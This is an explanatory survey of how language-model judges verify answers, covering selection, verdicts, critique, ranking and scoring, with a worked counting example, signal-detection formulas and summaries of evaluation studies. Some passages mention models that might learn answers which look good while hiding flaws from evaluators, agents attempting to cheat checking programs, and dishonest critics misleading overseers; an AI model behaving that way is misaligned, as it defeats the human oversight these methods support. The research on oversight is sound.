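# Discrimination, critique, ranking and scoring: four forms of verification

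## What it means to check an answer: four different tasks

In research on artificial intelligence, generation means producing an answer to a question or task, and verification means judging an existing answer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write proofs, programs and summaries. Developers also use them to verify such work, because there is far more of it than people can read. The person or model that verifies an answer is called the judge.

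Verifying an answer can mean saying whether it is right, what is wrong with it, whether it is better than another answer, or how good it is. A judge who does one of these well may do another badly. The common claim that checking is easier than producing is therefore ambiguous. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out in *The Future of Facts* that researchers speak of "the" gap between generation and verification in settings as different as recalling a fact, writing code and judging prose, with no shared vocabulary to distinguish them. They propose sorting the cases by subject matter, but the kind of judgment also varies within each subject. A judge can be asked for a yes or no, or for a mark out of ten, whether the answer is a capital city, a program or a poem.

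### One question, three answers

How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 5? There are 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5, which makes 533, but that sum counts the 66 multiples of 15 twice. The right answer is 333 + 200 − 66 = 467.

Suppose three people hand in answers. Answer A is 467. Answer B is 533, because its writer added the two counts and stopped. Answer C is 466. Its writer knew to subtract the overlap, but divided 1,000 by 15, got 66.67 and rounded up to 67.

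| Task | The judge receives | The judge returns | On the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination: selection | a question and several answers, one of them right | the right answer | A |
| Discrimination: verdict | a question and one answer | yes or no | A: yes. B: no. C: no |
| Critique | a question and one answer | a stated flaw | B counts the multiples of 15 twice |
| Ranking | a question and two or more answers | an order | A, then C, then B |
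| Scoring | a question and one answer | a number on a fixed scale | C: perhaps 8 out of 10 if method earns marks, 0 if only the result counts |

Discrimination is telling right answers from wrong ones, and it comes in two kinds. In selection, the judge knows that one of the given answers is right. A judge choosing between A and B need only notice that some numbers are multiples of both 3 and 5, so the true count must be lower than 533. That is enough to pick A without working out 467. In a verdict, the judge has no guarantee that any answer is right. A judge who sees only C has no alternatives to eliminate and has to get the overlap right to within a single number.

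*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the relation between judging whether an answer is correct and selecting the correct answer from several options. A system that judges perfectly could also select perfectly, by checking each option until it finds the correct one. The reverse doesn't hold, because a system that can only select has no way to reject a wrong answer when it is the only option.

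A critique states what is wrong with an answer, specifically enough for someone else to check. A verdict can be correct without explaining the error. For example, a few lines of brute-force code can go through all thousand numbers, count 467 and reject B with certainty, but the count doesn't show where B went wrong.

The critique check is deciding whether a flaw somebody has stated is real and whether it matters. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking mathematical work in which one component proposes errors and another classes each as not real, minor or substantial. The objection that B forgot to include 1,000 among the multiples of 5 is not real, since the 200 multiples include 1,000. The objection that C should have subtracted 66 is real, but whether it is minor depends on what the answer is for. It is probably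 minor in a lesson about overlapping sets, but not if someone is about to order that many chairs.

Ranking identifies the better answer without establishing whether any of the answers is good. C ranks above B because it uses the right method and is off by 1, while B is off by 66, but both are wrong. A judge who sees only B and C and puts C first has ranked them correctly, but a reader who concludes from this that C is correct is mistaken.

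Scoring places one answer on a scale that is supposed to hold across questions, so that an 8 means the same whatever the question. As Answer C shows, much depends on the rule behind the scale. Teachers know this problem as partial credit. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) studies it in language models by having a judge mark a single student solution against a marking guide, which makes the result sensitive to missing steps and to decisions about how much credit a half-right argument deserves. A judge's scores also do not reliably produce the ranking it would give directly. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes a judge that scores one output 5 and another 4 but may not consistently prefer the first when it compares the two side by side.

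People who build judge models already use roughly these categories. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained judges on 2.5 million examples of five tasks, each defined by its input and output: choosing the better of two answers, finding errors step by step, giving a yes or no with a correct answer to compare against, giving a yes or no without one, and rating a single answer from 1 to 5. Their judges normally write a critique before the judgment, but the prompt can tell them to skip it. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) has a similar list of scoring, pairwise comparison, ranking, multiple-choice selection and critique.

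### What papers mean by "discrimination"

The vocabulary is much less settled than the tasks, especially the word "discrimination". Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) use it to mean a verdict in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an OpenAI study that compares generation, discrimination and critique. The model reads a question and an answer and outputs whether the answer contains flaws. Chandak and colleagues use "discrimination" to mean selection and call the verdict "verification". The claim "discrimination is easier than verification" therefore makes good sense in Chandak and colleagues' 2025 vocabulary but very little in that of the 2022 study.

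*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "discrimination" in another sense. A model chooses the best of several answers that it has generated itself. All of them may be wrong, in which case even the best choice scores nothing. The paper distinguishes this from earlier work in which a model had to find a known correct answer among distractors.

Engineers also use "discriminative" to describe how a verifier works, whatever its output is used for. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a "discriminative verifier" is a model that reads an answer and outputs only a number in one pass, without writing any reasoning first.

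Even within one study, a task's name may not match what was measured. Saunders and colleagues trained their models to give verdicts, but they measured the skill through best-of-N, which draws N answers to one question and keeps the one the judge prefers, with N set to 2. One good reason for this was that a judge can look good at verdicts merely by recognising which questions are hard, and comparing answers to the same question removes that advantage. But the result measures how well the model's verdicts rank two answers. The safest way to read any claim about discrimination is to check what the judge received and what it had to return.

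### Reference answers and the two kinds of error

A reference answer is a known correct answer that a judge can compare other answers with. A judge that has the reference answer, 467, can quickly mark A, B or C. Without it, the judge has to solve the problem or find another way to check. Chandak and colleagues measured how much a reference helps on hard questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. They measured each judge's agreement with the true marks on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference.

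A reference answer is less useful when many different answers are right. If the task is to name an odd number and the reference answer is 7, comparing 9 with it doesn't show whether 9 is correct, but a judge who inspects 9 directly can see that it is odd. The reference may also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checking, reports that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems.

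A judge can pass a wrong answer, which is a false acceptance, or fail a right one, which is a false rejection. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a model that may deny that the capital of France is Paris, or agree that it is London. The two errors often have different causes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that compares answers by fixed rules and rejects 12/36 because the reference answer is 1/3. A language model is unlikely to make that mistake, but a confident opening phrase can mislead it into passing a wrong solution. Gupta and Joshi report that when Cai and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge on 500 mathematics problems, the rule-based program produced 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances, while the language model produced 16.2% false rejections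 and 33.6% false acceptances.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model. Models that judge answers without a reference do seem to be lenient. Chandak and colleagues found that over 80% of the errors of two strong models were false acceptances. But models tend to produce strict checkers when they write a checking program instead of judging the answer themselves. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write programs to check the work of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer. The programs from all 19 models were better at rejecting invalid work than at accepting valid work. In one group of tasks, the programs that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote rejected every attempt to cheat them but accepted only 23% of the valid solutions. *Veritas* (2026) also reports that model-written checkers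 lean towards strictness, while the official checkers that come with the benchmarks lean towards leniency.

How well a judge checks answers depends on the answers as well as on the judge. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that how often a model recognised a right answer depended on the difficulty of the problem, while how often it caught a wrong one depended on the ability of the model that wrote it. The overall percentage of correct verdicts doesn't show these differences, because it counts rejected right answers and accepted wrong ones together.

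### What an overseer needs to know

For someone responsible for the work of an AI system, the lumping can be expensive. Nie and colleagues consider research problems on which a model proposes many solutions, few are valid, and human experts must confirm whatever the judge lets through. Suppose one solution in a hundred is valid. A judge that rejects everything is then right 99% of the time, and loses every discovery. They therefore put a ceiling on false rejections and, under that ceiling, try to make false acceptances as rare as possible. If *p* is the share of valid solutions, *a* the rate at which the judge accepts invalid ones and *r* the rate at which it rejects valid ones, then the number of solutions an expert must read for each valid one found is

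1 + (1 − *p*) × *a* / (*p* × (1 − *r*)).

Without a judge, the expert reads a hundred solutions. With a judge that accepts 10% of the invalid solutions and rejects 5% of the valid ones, the expert reads about 11. Halving the false acceptances reduces that to about 6. Halving the false rejections instead hardly changes the number, but it lets the expert see some valid solutions that the judge would otherwise have rejected.

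This overseer needs verdicts because the decision is whether to read an answer or discard it. Best-of-N, by contrast, needs only a ranking of answers to the same question, and it can work quite well with that. Montgomery and colleagues had a model answer problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. It got 51.9% right with a single attempt and 60.8% when their judge picked from 32 attempts. Taking the most common of the 32 answers, with no judge, did better still, at 66.6%. But if every attempt is wrong, the judge can only pick a wrong answer. Given B and C, best-of-N returns C, with no warning that 466 is wrong.

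Someone who wants to repair B rather than discard it needs a critique, but the judge may invent flaws or miss the serious one. An overseer who has a thousand answers, each to a different question, and time to read only fifty needs scores, because ranking the answers to each question separately is little help in choosing which fifty to read. Those scores need a common scale, so that a 6 in algebra means about the same as a 6 in chemistry.

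## Discrimination: choosing the right answer and judging a single answer

The same judge can score very differently on selection and on verdicts, although researchers often treat the two as interchangeable measures of whether a model "can tell right from wrong".

### What a perfect selector cannot do

Chandak and colleagues define both tasks through oracles, imaginary judges that never make a mistake. A selection oracle receives a question, one of its correct answers and some wrong answers, and returns the correct one. A verdict oracle receives a question and any response, and returns 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it isn't.

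The verdict oracle can replace the selection oracle, but not the reverse. Suppose someone tries to get a verdict on a response by having the selection oracle choose between it and an answer they know to be wrong. If the response is right, the oracle picks it. But if the response is wrong, neither answer is right, and the definition doesn't specify what the oracle returns, so it may well return the response. Pairing the response with an answer known to be right doesn't help either, because that requires already having the right answer.

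Test designers sometimes try to close this gap by adding "none of the above" to the options. Chandak and colleagues point out that the judge then has to decide whether each option is correct, rather than pick the most plausible one. In the counting example, a judge who sees 533, 466 and "none of the above" can't get the question right by noticing that 466 is the closer of the two numbers.

Choosing an answer by giving a yes-or-no verdict on each option requires a perfect judge. A fallible judge may say yes to two options or to none, and then the verdicts don't identify a choice. If the judge also has some level of confidence in each option, it can pick the one with the highest confidence, even if that confidence is too low for a yes.

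### Why the same judge does better at choosing

The standard way to compare the two tasks in psychology is signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener heard a faint tone, but it also applies to medical diagnosis and jury decisions.

In this theory, each answer gives the judge an impression of correctness, which can be represented as a number. Right answers make a stronger impression on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The usual version assumes that the impressions in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The judge's sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A judge with a *d′* of 0 can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

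To give a verdict, the judge also needs a bar that an impression has to clear to earn a yes. If *H* is the share of right answers that clear the bar and *F* the share of wrong ones that do, the formula that Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) give in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* is

*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*),

where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Moving the bar changes both *H* and *F*, but leaves *d′* where it was. The neutral position, as Landy explains in *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter, is halfway between the two averages. A right answer then clears the bar with probability Φ(*d′*/2), and a wrong one falls short of it with the same probability. For a judge with a *d′* of 1, that makes 69% of verdicts correct.

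A judge choosing between one right and one wrong answer picks the one that gives the stronger impression, so it doesn't need a bar. The right answer's impression is stronger by *d′* on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of √2 because the variances of the two impressions add. The choice is therefore right with probability Φ(*d′*/√2), which is 76% for the same judge. The table extends the calculation to other sensitivities and to a choice from ten answers.

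| Sensitivity (*d′*) | Verdict on one answer, neutral bar | Choice from two answers | Choice from ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% | 34% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% | 67% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% | 90% |

If one experiment finds that a model picks the right answer from a pair 76% of the time, and another finds that it judges single answers correctly 69% of the time, the two experiments may have measured the same level of ability.

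The calculation assumes equal spread, which Stanislaw and Todorov warn is often doubtful. It also assumes that the judge's impressions of the two answers in a pair are independent, although answers to the same question have a lot in common. For example, a familiar topic might make both look more convincing, which would distort a verdict on either answer but cancel out when the judge compares them. If half of the variance in the judge's impressions came from the question and half from the answer, a judge with a *d′* of 1 would choose correctly 84% of the time, while its verdicts on single answers would still be right only 69% of the time.

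### Options that give the answer away

A judge can also choose correctly without understanding the question. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to answer multiple-choice tests from the options alone. They trained it on one part of each test and evaluated it on another.

One of the tests was TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. Turner and Kurzeja had shown that a solver could do well on the original version by looking for the odd one out among the four options. A revised version prevents this by giving only one right and one wrong option per question, but the trained model still reached 83%, against 50% for guessing. On MMLU, a four-option test of academic and professional knowledge, it reached 39%, against 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten options, it reached 41%, against 10%. A language model wrote the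 additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options are easier to spot. On MMMU-Pro, which asks questions about images, their model reached 51% without seeing the image or the question.

These numbers show that the options contain clues, but not how much an ordinary model relies on them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro when it saw only the options. A model that can also read the question may not need the clues. Still, a correct selection is fairly weak evidence that the judge could have recognised the answer without seeing the alternatives. Asking for a verdict on a single answer removes the clues that come from comparing options, but a machine-written wrong answer may still have a recognisable style.

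### How well each test predicts a model's own answers

Multiple-choice tests are popular because they are easy to mark, and people often treat the results as a measure of what a model can produce. Chandak and colleagues tested this interpretation on the hardest problems in MATH. They had Qwen2.5-7B write answers, marked them with a program, and then measured how closely other methods matched those marks question by question, on a scale where 1 again means perfect agreement.

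For Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice reached an agreement of only 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had picked the right option for a problem it couldn't solve on its own. Agreement rose to 0.43 when the model gave a separate verdict on every option and got credit only if all its verdicts were right. Both figures measure how well the model's judgments of ready-made options predict its own answers. DeepSeek v3's 0.72 without a reference answer measures how well a second model marks the answers Qwen2.5-7B wrote, so the higher figure doesn't show that giving verdicts is easier than selecting an option.

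The per-option verdicts also show that two methods can give similar totals without being equivalent. They put the model's accuracy at about 50%, and comparison with the reference answers put it at about 52%. But the agreement between the two methods was 0.43, which means that they often disagreed about which questions the model could answer. The totals were close because the disagreements in each direction roughly cancelled out.

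Comparison with a reference also did better on two tests with answers in ordinary language, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Chandak and colleagues marked about 800 model answers by hand for each test, then kept only the questions that had a single right answer and made sense without the options. This left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, so the result covers only the questions on which comparison is most likely to work. Their example of a task outside this group is to draw a network that contains a loop. Finding a loop in the answer is simple, but deciding whether the answer has the same structure as a reference network can be much harder. They didn't test whether a model could fool the comparison by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

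### Is a verdict as hard as an answer?

Another result from Chandak and colleagues seems to bear directly on whether checking an answer is easier than producing one. They compared selection, verdicts and generation on MMLU-Pro and MATH, using models of different sizes. The models were far better at selection than at generation, but their verdict scores were close to their generation scores, and the smaller models did worse at verdicts. Chandak and colleagues conclude that accurate verdicts can be almost as hard as generation.

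Much depends on the rule for giving credit. As before, the model must accept the right option and reject every wrong one. A judge that correctly classifies 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones would, if its errors are independent, get all ten options of an MMLU-Pro question right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. By the signal detection formulas, this judge has a *d′* of about 2.6 and would pick the right option out of ten about 82% of the time. An experimenter could thus report 90%, 82% or 35% for the same judge, depending on the test.

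The errors probably aren't independent. A model that has worked out the answer will tend to accept one option and reject the other nine, while a model that has worked out a wrong answer may make two mistakes on the same question. The more the errors cluster in particular questions, the further the score rises from 35% towards 90%, so the accuracy of individual verdicts can't be calculated from the published scores. As a rough comparison, the largest models produced correct answers to about 60% of the questions, and a verdict score of 60% would require about 95% accuracy on each of the ten options if the errors were independent.

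The strict rule makes sense, though, because it gives no credit to a judge that rejects every answer. Such a judge would get 90% if each of the ten options counted separately. *Variation in Verification* uses a less severe remedy, balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects, so a judge that always says no gets 50%.

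Chandak and colleagues found that judging all the options of a question correctly is about as hard for these models as answering it. An overseer with one answer to check makes only one judgment, and the finding doesn't establish that this is as hard as answering the question. How the two compare also depends on how many correct answers the question has.

### How the share of right answers changes a verdict

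The judge that always says no is an extreme case of a general problem. The accuracy of verdicts depends on how many of the answers are right in the first place, which statisticians call the base rate. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the accuracy that a judge could get without reading anything. If α is the share of wrong answers, their measure is

(1 − α) × (share of right answers accepted) + α × (share of wrong answers rejected) − max(α, 1 − α).

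If 10% of the answers are wrong, a judge that accepts every answer is 90% accurate, so a judge must be more than 90% accurate to be useful by this measure.

This can be a very demanding standard. Suppose that one answer in ten is right and the judge's *d′* is 1. With a neutral bar, 69% of its verdicts are right, which is 21 points worse than rejecting everything. The judge can improve its accuracy by raising the bar. Landy gives a formula for the best position when both kinds of error cost the same:

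bar = *d′*/2 + ln(share of wrong answers / share of right answers) / *d′*,

measured upwards from the average impression that wrong answers make. Here that comes to 0.5 + ln 9, or about 2.7. The judge now rejects more than 95% of the right answers, and its accuracy is 90.1%. After Davidson and colleagues' correction, a tenth of a percentage point remains. A judge that would choose correctly from three pairs out of four is close to worthless here if the aim is to maximise the number of correct verdicts.

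The aim is usually different, because the two errors are rarely equally bad. Landy's example is an airport baggage screener, for whom a false alarm means searching a suitcase and a miss could mean a bomb on a plane. Because bombs are rare, the screener has reason to require more evidence before raising the alarm, but the disaster that could follow a miss is a reason to require less. Landy adds that people seem to be bad at finding the best threshold when the base rate is far from 50%.

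Judges with the same ability may also use different bars. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that in 1949 a president of the Radiological Society of North America observed that radiologists often classified the same X-ray differently. Researchers later realised that this was partly because the radiologists required different amounts of evidence. Radiologists then learned to read all the images with a low bar and re-examine the positive ones with a high bar.

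For similar reasons, a judge that does well on a balanced test may do poorly when right answers are rare. Suppose it correctly judges 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. In a balanced set, 90% of the answers it accepts are right, but if only 10% of the answers in a set are right, half of those it accepts are wrong. Selection avoids this problem because the format fixes the number of right answers at one.

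### The lean towards yes

Language models often accept answers too readily. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges of solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems. The best three gave correct verdicts about 89% of the time, and 60 to 65% of their errors were false acceptances. Chandak and colleagues found a stronger bias toward acceptance in judges without a reference answer. The judges in *SLMJury* had one, which should have made wrong answers much easier to catch, so any bias toward acceptance is somewhat surprising.

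The share of errors that are false acceptances is also a poor guide to the error rates. Suppose that 80% of the answers are right, that the judge makes errors on 10% of all answers, and that 62% of those errors are false acceptances. The judge would then pass 31% of the wrong answers and fail fewer than 5% of the right ones. Laddha and colleagues used answers from two models, which solved 95% and 82% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Wrong answers were scarce, at least on those problems, so the judges' false acceptance rate may have been a good deal higher than one would guess from the 60 to 65% share.

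Instructions can change how strictly a model judges answers, and for weaker judges a few words in the prompt can affect accuracy as much as a considerable difference in ability. When Laddha and colleagues told judges to be lenient, give partial credit and overlook minor errors, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 87% to 77% because it began to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. When they told judges to be strict, the accuracy of Phi-4-mini with written reasoning before each verdict fell from 88% to 76% because it began to reject right answers. Qwen3-14B hardly changed under either instruction when it gave quick verdicts.

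### Wrong answers from better writers

Some wrong answers are also more convincing than others. *Variation in Verification* tested 14 open models and GPT-4o in every combination of writer and judge. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its balanced accuracy would be under 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

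This happens because stronger and weaker writers make different kinds of mistakes. Weaker writers contradict themselves or make other visible errors. A stronger writer may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so that each later step looks fine. Judges also found right solutions by stronger writers slightly easier to accept. They may have lowered their bar for well-written work, but the pattern can arise without that. If good writing makes every solution more convincing, and wrong ones most of all, right and wrong solutions overlap more in how convincing they are, and *d′* falls.

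False rejections, by contrast, could come from a judge's own mistakes. The judges in *Variation in Verification* tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, and on hard problems, 39% of the false rejections contained such a mistake. This helps explain why problem difficulty mainly affected how well judges recognised right answers.

Persuasive reasoning can mislead a judge even when it has the reference answer. In *SLMJury*, Qwen2.5-3B gave correct verdicts on 96% of the solutions in GSM-Plus, a set of varied grade-school math problems, when it had to answer at once. When it could reason at length, its accuracy fell to 86%. Most of the new errors were on solutions with partly correct reasoning but a wrong final answer, where the judge followed the solution's argument and ended up accepting it.

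### Saying yes to two incompatible answers

Verdicts on separate answers can also contradict each other. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, so the facts couldn't have been in the models' earlier training data. Once a model had learned a fact, they rewrote the training sentences to give a different answer and continued training. They then asked the model to produce the answer, and separately asked whether each of the two answers was correct.

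The models switched to the new answer when they had to produce one, but they could still confirm both the old and the new answer as correct. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. They think it arises because nothing in the training indicated that the old answer was now wrong. They expect the same to happen with real facts, because someone reporting that a company has a new chief executive, for instance, rarely adds that earlier statements about who runs it are out of date.

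A selection test wouldn't reveal this, because a model that has to choose between the old and the new answer can name only one. If it names the new one, it appears to have learned the update perfectly. Asking the model to judge each answer separately exposes the contradiction, but only if the tester includes the old answer. Davidson and colleagues note that a model can much more easily deny that the capital of France is "Banana" than deny that it is London. A judge can therefore score very well on a test whose wrong answers are all like "Banana" and still accept outdated answers in practice.

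## Critique: saying what is wrong

Someone who isn't sure whether to trust a judge can do little with a verdict of "no" alone, but may well be able to check a critique that says what is wrong.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines a critique as a claim about an answer plus a witness, which is whatever a verifier needs to evaluate the claim. A witness of error can be a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction between two lines. A witness is useful because the verifier has to look at only a small part of the answer. A reader who could never confirm a 50-page proof may still see that one step doesn't follow from the one before it.

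In the counting example, "533 is too high" is a claim without a witness. If the critic adds that 15 is a multiple of both 3 and 5, and so appears in both counts, the reader can check that quickly. Answer C assumes that there are 67 multiples of 15 up to 1,000, and the witness against it is a single multiplication, 67 × 15 = 1,005. The reader can make both checks without knowing that the right answer is 467.

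Marro and colleagues distinguish three types of claim. An incorrectness claim points to a specific error in the answer. An ill-posedness claim is that the question is flawed, for example because it has two readings with different answers. A defender of C might argue that "from 1 to 1,000" could exclude 1,000, which would make 466 correct, though few readers would accept this. An obscurity claim is that the answer leaves out too much for anyone to check it with reasonable effort.

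Of these, only an incorrectness claim shows that an answer is wrong. If someone gives the correct answer, "467", without showing any working, an obscurity claim may well succeed, and the answer then loses under the rules that Marro and colleagues use.

Some tasks have few witnesses or none. Marro and colleagues mention subjective judgments, and claims that something exists when the answer gives no way to find it. Omissions are also awkward, because a reader can check that a summary leaves something out only by going back to the original text. Most of the critiques written by Saunders and colleagues' models were about omissions.

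### Finding flaws and checking them

One serious flaw is enough to reject an answer, but a critic who wants to repair it has to find them all, because a programmer who fixes the only bug in a report still ships the unreported ones. Critics also can't easily tell when a list of flaws is complete. Saunders and colleagues told their reviewers to take enough time to cover all possible critiques at least 90% of the time, but nobody had a full list to compare the results with.

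Checking a critique can give a different result from checking the answer. In the protocol of Marro and colleagues, if the adjudicator finds that the answer has a flaw, but not the one the critic named, the adjudicator rejects the critique, and the answer survives although the adjudicator believes it is wrong. The adjudicator also rejects critiques that are correct but trivial, such as a complaint about inconsistent notation. A critique with several claims succeeds if at least one is correct and substantial.

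People who design oversight schemes often assume that the critique check is easy. Marro and colleagues tested this with eight models, which wrote questions in 44 areas of mathematics, answered each other's questions and criticised each other's answers. The researchers used a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, as a stand-in for the truth. By its grading, the share of correct answers ranged from 16% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 99% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale. But every model's verdicts on critiques matched GPT-5.4's at least 88% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's matched 95% of the time. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

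This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the critiques were valid. A panel of models unanimously upheld 566 of the claims of error and unanimously rejected only 10. The published F1 scores, which ignore cases where both sides reject a critique, also imply that such cases were rare. A checker that upheld every critique would have agreed with GPT-5.4 about as often as the models did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether weak models can recognise a false critique, which an overseer would need to do if a critic were careless or dishonest.

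Checking critiques also looks harder outside mathematics. In a study by Saunders and colleagues, reviewers agreed about 75% of the time on which critique of a summary was more helpful. They agreed about as often when they compared the summaries themselves, so judging critiques instead of answers did not make them more consistent.

### When nobody finds a flaw

A valid witness refutes an answer even if every other critic found nothing. Finding no error is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because the critics may have missed one. Marro and colleagues call an answer "critique-resilient" if it survives a particular group of critics, with a particular verifier and budget for checking.

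How much survival is worth depends on the quality of the search. Suppose a share *p* of the answers is right, the critics find a valid flaw in a share *s* of the wrong ones, and the verifier never upholds a false critique. The share of right answers among the survivors is then

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*)).

If half the answers are right and the critics expose 90% of the wrong ones, 91% of the remaining answers are right. If the critics expose only 30%, the figure is 59%. Adding critics helps only if they notice errors the others miss.

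One can estimate how many errors go unrefuted without knowing the right answers. If two unrefuted answers to the same question contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare 3,779 pairs of unrefuted answers, and it judged 160 (4.2%) to be incompatible. This probably understates the problem, since two answers with the same mistake don't contradict each other.

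The rate was 14.5% to 18.3% in pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and at most 0.4% in pairs from the four strongest models. Those four models got 97% to 99% of their answers right, so there were few errors to miss. Marro and colleagues see the low rate as a sign that fewer errors will escape as models improve, but it doesn't show that critics would catch a strong model's mistakes on questions that are difficult for it.

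### The 2022 experiment

Saunders and colleagues worried that a model trained to please human evaluators might learn to produce answers that look good but have flaws the evaluators miss. A critic could point out those flaws only if it could put them into words. They therefore wanted to know how often a model that can detect a flaw can also explain it.

They fine-tuned five language models of different ability, each on all the tasks together, so that the critic would know whatever the writer knew. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. In one example, the narrator thanks "Minecraft Steve", a video game character, and the summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should mention the video game setting.

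The experiment also included tasks where a program could check both the answers and the critiques. In the addition task, the model added two six-digit numbers, and a critique had to name a wrong digit and give the right one. In 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, the model had to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a formula held, and a critique had to name a clause that didn't. In RACE, a reading test, a critique had to name a question with a wrong answer and give the correct option.

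To put generation, discrimination and critique on one axis, Saunders and colleagues measured both kinds of judgment by best-of-2 and compared the results with a single answer:

- **Generation** is the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discrimination** is the average quality after the model estimates, for each of two answers, the probability that it has a flaw, and keeps the answer with the lower probability.
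- **Critique** is the average quality after the model writes a critique of each answer, a human or a program judges the critiques, and the answer with the less serious valid flaw wins.

Suppose a model makes two independent attempts at each addition problem, and each attempt has a 50% chance of being right. Choosing between the attempts at random gives 50% accuracy. A perfect judge would reach 75%, because both attempts are wrong a quarter of the time. If choosing by the model's own verdicts gives 70% and choosing by its critiques gives 65%, discrimination exceeds critique by 5 percentage points.

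A positive gap between generation and discrimination means the model can tell, to some extent, which of its answers are worse. A positive gap between generation and critique means showing the model's critiques to a person helps that person pick better answers. The critique-discrimination gap is the amount by which discrimination exceeds critique. If it is positive, the model can use information about an answer's flaws that its critiques don't convey.

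| Task | What a critique must contain | Which gave better choices |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | any flaw that a human accepts | discrimination |
| 3-SAT | a clause that doesn't hold | discrimination |
| Addition | a wrong digit and its correct value | critique |
| RACE | a wrongly answered question and the correct option | critique |

Choosing among answers by discrimination or critique usually gave better results than taking a single answer, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own summaries, which were harder to criticise than those of smaller models. But they also got better at discrimination, and on summaries the gap between discrimination and critique stayed about the same at every size. The human chose better with eight critiques of each summary than with one, but still appeared to fall short of discrimination. On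 most of the tasks where a program checked the answers, the gap may have narrowed with size, though on RACE it widened.

The result for summaries depends on human judgments of quality, and Saunders and colleagues found in a separate test that people miss many flaws unless a model points them out. They trained their models only to imitate human examples, without reinforcement learning, so the gap they measured in 2022 is weak evidence of how large the gap is in current models.

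### Why critique sometimes came out ahead

A model could explain flaws better than it could detect them, which seems odd. Part of the explanation is that a human or program decided whether the model's critiques were valid, and this decision determined which answer won, whereas nobody corrected the model's verdicts.

The advantage can be considerable even for a critic that knows nothing. Suppose a reading test has two questions with four options each, and one set of answers is entirely right while the other contains one mistake. The critic picks a question at random and proposes one of the three other options at random. It has a one in six chance of stating a valid critique of the set with the mistake, and no chance of doing so for the right set. If the critique is valid, the program identifies the worse set. Otherwise, a coin toss decides. The better set wins with probability 1/6 + 5/6 ×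 1/2, or about 58%, compared with 50% when a judge that knows equally little gives only a verdict.

Saunders and colleagues propose a fairer comparison in which the model also has to judge whether its own critique is valid. They suspect that discrimination would then beat critique on addition and RACE too, but they didn't test this. They expect the advantage to shrink as models improve, because a good critic has less need to guess. The same bias may make the positive gaps on summaries and 3-SAT too small, since discrimination won there even though only the critiques had help from the ground truth.

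Critique could also be better for a legitimate reason. Writing out a possible flaw gives a model room to reason before anyone judges the answer, while the verdict in this experiment was a single probability. And if a human will check the critiques in practice, the measure correctly describes what the model and human can do together, but it overstates what the model can do alone.

### Flaws that a judge can detect but not explain

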